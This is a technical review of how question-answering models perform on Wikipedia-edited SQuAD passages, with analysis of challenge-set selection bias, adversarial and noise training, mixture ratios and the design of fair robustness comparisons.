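Wu and colleagues tested 16 encoders, including several versions of BERT, on all the edited passages. F1 fell by at most 1.0% of its original value on SQuAD 1.1 and 1.5% on SQuAD 2.0. The largest drop they report for any subset is 3.06%, for an ALBERT model on the answerable questions in SQuAD 2.0. The two versions of BERT-large lost 0.35% and 0.63% on SQuAD 1.1.

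One reason is that many edits don't change the sentence containing the answer. That sentence was unchanged in 71.5% of the answerable questions that every encoder got right both before and after the edit, compared with 34.5% of those that at least one encoder got wrong after the edit. The odds of a failure were therefore almost five times as high when the edit changed the answer sentence.

The purpose of the edit mattered much less. Copy-editing, which is meant to improve a passage, accounted for more than 40% of the failures, apparently because it often changes the answer sentence. Vandalism sometimes led a model to the right answer. The number of bytes changed was almost uncorrelated with failure.

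The averages also hide changes in opposite directions. On SQuAD 2.0, the uncased version of BERT-base lost 1.88% on answerable questions but gained 0.94% on unanswerable ones, for an overall loss of 0.49%. A model that returned "no answer" more often after an edit would show the same pattern. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) describes a similar problem in language models given irrelevant text along with a question. Overall accuracy hides changes in individual answers, which generally become less stable as the irrelevant text gets longer.

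### Challenge sets built from failures

Differences of 1% are too small for comparing training methods, so Wu and colleagues built two harder test sets from questions that encoders had failed. For each pair of passage versions, they proceeded as follows:

1. They treated the earlier version as the original and counted the failures across all encoders and questions. A failure meant an exact match on the original and an F1 below 0.4 on the edited version.
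2. They swapped the two versions and counted again.
3. They kept the order that produced more failures and dropped every question that no encoder had failed.

Some of the "edited" passages may therefore be older than the "originals". The SQuAD 1.1 challenge set has 234 questions about 184 passages. The SQuAD 2.0 challenge set has 442 questions about 214 passages, and 226 of those questions are unanswerable.

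A large drop on these sets is weak evidence of how often Wikipedia edits cause errors, because the researchers removed the questions where the edits caused none. The selection also makes it harder to judge retraining. Suppose a model has an even chance of answering each version of a question correctly. If a researcher keeps only the questions it got right on the original and wrong on the edited version, it will score 100% on the originals and 0% on the edited versions. If the same model is trained again on the same clean data with a new random seed, it will score about 50% on both, so the gap will disappear even though the model has learned nothing about edits.

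The effect is weaker in the real challenge sets because 16 encoders contributed failures and many errors recur from run to run. After any retraining, it still raises scores on edited passages and lowers them on originals. A second run of each model, trained on clean text, would show how large the effect is, but the published comparison includes only the models before and after training on edits.

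### Training on real edits

Wu and colleagues used the revision histories of 392 articles in SQuAD's training set to collect 5,262 edited passages with 22,033 questions for SQuAD 1.1, and 5,311 passages with 32,993 questions for SQuAD 2.0. They added these passages and questions to the original training data and retrained six encoders. The table shows F1 before and after retraining for DistilBERT (a smaller, compressed BERT), BERT-large and DeBERTa-large. The relative drop is the difference between original and edited F1, divided by original F1. The recovered share uses exact-match errors, with the original passages as the clean text.

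| Model and challenge set | Original passages | Edited passages | Relative drop | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, SQuAD 1.1 | 70.45 → 63.44 | 47.60 → 51.87 | 32.4% → 18.2% | 11% |
| BERT-large, SQuAD 1.1 | 83.66 → 80.14 | 70.23 → 67.50 | 16.1% → 15.8% | −25% |
| DeBERTa-large, SQuAD 1.1 | 92.50 → 91.84 | 78.48 → 81.53 | 15.2% → 11.2% | 23% |
| DistilBERT, SQuAD 2.0 | 59.08 → 55.40 | 43.30 → 45.51 | 26.7% → 17.9% | 18% |
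| BERT-large, SQuAD 2.0 | 68.35 → 69.31 | 55.04 → 59.53 | 19.5% → 14.1% | 40% |
| DeBERTa-large, SQuAD 2.0 | 86.65 → 85.10 | 73.00 → 74.48 | 15.8% → 12.5% | 8% |

After retraining, BERT-large did worse on both the original and edited SQuAD 1.1 passages, even though its relative drop narrowed slightly. Exact answers fell from 185 to 175 on the original passages and from 149 to 140 on the edited ones. The relative drop narrowed only because F1 fell by a slightly larger percentage on the original passages (4.2%) than on the edited ones (3.9%), so a robustness ratio is misleading without absolute scores. The recovered share is negative because it compares errors on edited text with a baseline that retraining doesn't change.

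DistilBERT's relative drop on SQuAD 1.1 fell from 32.4% to 18.2% after retraining, the largest improvement of all. But 62% of the reduction in the F1 gap between original and edited text came from lower scores on the original passages. The retrained model answered six more edited questions exactly, but 17 fewer original ones. The relative drop alone is therefore a very misleading measure of what the training did.

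After retraining, all six encoders answered between five and 23 more questions exactly on the edited SQuAD 2.0 passages. BERT-large gained the most, and it also answered seven more questions exactly on the original passages. By McNemar's test, its gain on the edited passages is significant if the original and retrained models disagreed on no more than 137 of the 442 questions. On SQuAD 1.1, four encoders gained between four and eight questions, while BERT-large lost nine and RoBERTa-large lost seven.

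It isn't clear why the SQuAD 2.0 results were better. The training set had 50% more edited questions, which may have helped. Also, more than half of the test questions are unanswerable, so a model could score higher by returning "no answer" more often. Separate scores for answerable and unanswerable questions would show whether the model had really improved or was just doing this.

The drops in score on original passages probably overstate how much the training hurts performance on ordinary clean text. The challenge sets contain only questions that at least one encoder had answered perfectly on the original, so a retrained model's score has more room to fall than to rise. The drops were smaller in tests on unselected text, such as 0.8 F1 points for BERT after typo training and at most about half a point after paraphrase training.

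### Artificial noise as training for real edits

Edit histories exist for Wikipedia but not for most document collections, so it would be convenient if artificial noise worked as well. Wu and colleagues tested thirteen kinds, all at a rate of 30%:

| Level | Perturbations |
|---|---|
| Character | scanning errors; random insertions; random substitutions; swaps of adjacent characters inside a word; unrestricted swaps |
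| Word, replaced or added | replacements predicted from context by RoBERTa; synonyms from PPDB; insertions predicted by RoBERTa; insertions chosen with GloVe vectors |
| Word, moved or removed | splitting a word in two; swapping neighbours; deleting random words; deleting a run of consecutive words |

The researchers retrained DeBERTa-large separately on each of the thirteen kinds of artificial noise and tested it on both challenge sets, then repeated the experiment with five other encoders on the SQuAD 1.1 challenge set. Artificial noise generally improved performance on real edits, in some cases more than training on real edits did. This differs from an earlier result in machine translation, where artificial noise did not prepare systems for natural errors. The researchers drew their conclusion about the thirteen kinds as a group and did not recommend any particular one. The benefit depended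 on the model's size and design, so a perturbation that works for DeBERTa may not be the right choice for BERT.

That result is useful but a little strange, because Wikipedia's editors don't delete random words or introduce scanning errors, so most of these perturbations give a model no practice with the changes in the test. Any benefit may come from something the perturbations share. Noisy copies could make a model less dependent on any single word. They also add training steps, and any retraining benefits from the way the challenge sets were chosen. Retraining on extra clean copies would separate these explanations. If it narrowed the gap by as much, the noise would have contributed nothing.

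Realistic typos may matter more in testing than in training. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a typo generator based on keyboard layouts and the way people type with two hands. Volunteers judged an average of 10.0 out of 15 of its English sentences to look natural, compared with 4.8 for a generator that ignored the keyboard. Language models performed better on the natural-looking typos, perhaps because they had seen similar ones in pre-training. Tests with unrealistic typos can therefore overstate how much real typos hurt performance.

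Wu and colleagues also found that adversarial training generally helped DistilBERT, the weakest model, the most. Weak models have more errors to correct. DistilBERT failed to match the reference on 138 of the 234 edited SQuAD 1.1 questions, while DeBERTa-large failed on 62. DeBERTa's pre-training was much more extensive, so it has presumably already learned most of what it could learn from noisy copies.

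The pattern is less clear in absolute terms. With training on real edits, DistilBERT had the largest reduction in relative drop on both challenge sets, but on SQuAD 2.0 BERT-large gained twice as many F1 points as DistilBERT on edited passages. On SQuAD 1.1, DeBERTa gained eight exact answers and DistilBERT gained six. Some of DistilBERT's advantage could also come from how the challenge sets were selected, since a model that contributed more failures to a set has more that can become correct answers by chance.

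### How much perturbed data to mix in

*Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, the January 2026 project on misleading sentences, compared five mixtures of clean SQuAD and AddSent training data. The model was ELECTRA-small, with 14 million parameters, and the scores are exact match:

| Clean to adversarial | AddSent | Clean SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 53.99 | 78.16 |
| 90 to 10 | 64.78 | 63.54 |
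| 80 to 20 | 66.57 | 62.85 |
| 70 to 30 | 50.90 | 50.19 |
| 60 to 40 | 47.02 | 48.82 |
| 50 to 50 | 45.62 | 44.87 |

The researchers call 80 to 20 the optimal ratio, and it does have the best AddSent score. It also cost the model more than 15 points on clean text. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the system will meet such passages. If training gains *g* points on perturbed text and loses *c* points on clean text, it reduces total errors only when the share of perturbed text exceeds

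c / (c + g)

For the 80-to-20 mixture, the break-even share of passages with a misleading sentence is 15.31 / (15.31 + 12.58), or 55%. A deployer who expected misleading sentences in fewer than half of the passages would do better not to train this model adversarially. By a similar calculation, the 80-to-20 mixture is better than the 90-to-10 mixture only if more than about 28% of passages contain a misleading sentence.

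The researchers attribute the collapse beyond 20% to the model's small size, arguing that it overfitted to the adversarial examples. But a model that had overfitted to AddSent's style should do well on AddSent, and this one scored lower there than it did when trained on clean data.

A shortage of data seems to me at least as likely.

The project had only 1,779 AddSent training examples. If every mixture used all of them, the 90-to-10 mixture had about 16,000 clean examples and the 50-to-50 mixture had 1,779. When the researchers added 715 adversarial examples of other kinds, the 50-to-50 mixture improved by about seven points on both tests, which is consistent with a shortage of data.

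A larger model, ELECTRA-base, did far better with the 80-to-20 mixture. Its AddSent score rose from 68.90 to 88.43 and its clean score from 85.46 to 89.97. The researchers conclude that enough capacity removes the trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy. However, overlap between the training and test data may have inflated these scores. The paper lists 10,570 SQuAD examples in one of its training mixtures, exactly the size of the development set used for the clean test. Its error analysis covers 3,560 AddSent examples, about twice the number used for training, and the paper does not state that the test excluded the training examples.

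The 80-to-20 ratio is only a first guess for typos, synonyms and paraphrases. The researchers ran the full comparison on one small model and one kind of attack, and they list paraphrases among the attacks they did not test. Results for look-alike characters were quite different, since BERT-large did well on them when half or all of its training passages were perturbed. Several other studies, including those on real edits (for SQuAD 1.1), letter swaps and paraphrased questions, also used about 20% perturbed data, but none compared it with other proportions.

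A better way to choose the proportion of perturbed examples is to keep all the clean examples and test mixtures with perturbed copies equal to 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% of their number, so that a higher proportion doesn't mean less clean data. Applying the break-even formula to results on questions set aside from both training and the final test then identifies the mixture that suits the expected traffic.

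### Large language models on the same passages

Generative models also make mistakes on the edited passages, although they were not used to choose the challenge sets. On the full edited sets, Wu and colleagues found drops of less than 1.4% for every model they tested except Falcon-7B, which lost 5.4% on SQuAD 2.0. On the SQuAD 1.1 challenge set, GPT-4o's response contained a reference answer for 93.2% of questions with the original passages and 85.9% with the edited ones. In one edited passage, a longer list of University of Chicago alumni led GPT-3.5 to name a former chief operating officer of Goldman Sachs when asked for its chief executive.

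These models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may do better. In a 2025 follow-up, *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, the same researchers tested eight language models on six datasets and found that performance declined as passages differed more from the Wikipedia text the models were pre-trained on.

### The minimum for a fair comparison

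A fair test of adversarial training needs three versions of the model. The first trains on the clean data alone, and the second on the clean data plus perturbed copies. The third is a control that trains on the clean data plus the same number of extra clean copies, for the same number of steps as the second. Without the control, a benefit from longer training can be mistaken for an effect of the perturbed copies. Each version needs several runs with different random seeds, ideally five.

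All of them should then answer questions about four kinds of text:

| Test text | What it measures |
|---|---|
| The full clean development set | The cost on ordinary text |
| New passages with the training perturbation | Whether the model learned to handle it |
| The same kind of change from different software | Whether the benefit depends on one generator |
| Real typos or edits, with answers checked by people | The likely benefit in use |

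Researchers must not choose test questions based on the errors of any model they are comparing. If random samples contain too few errors, researchers can use a separate group of models to select hard questions and leave those models out of the results.

For every combination of model and test set, the report should give the number of correct answers alongside any ratio. It should also keep the individual answers for paired significance tests. Each test set needs enough questions to detect the differences of interest. If two models disagree on 20% of questions, a test set of 234 questions gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about eight percentage points. Detecting a two-point difference with the same chance would take nearly 4,000 questions.
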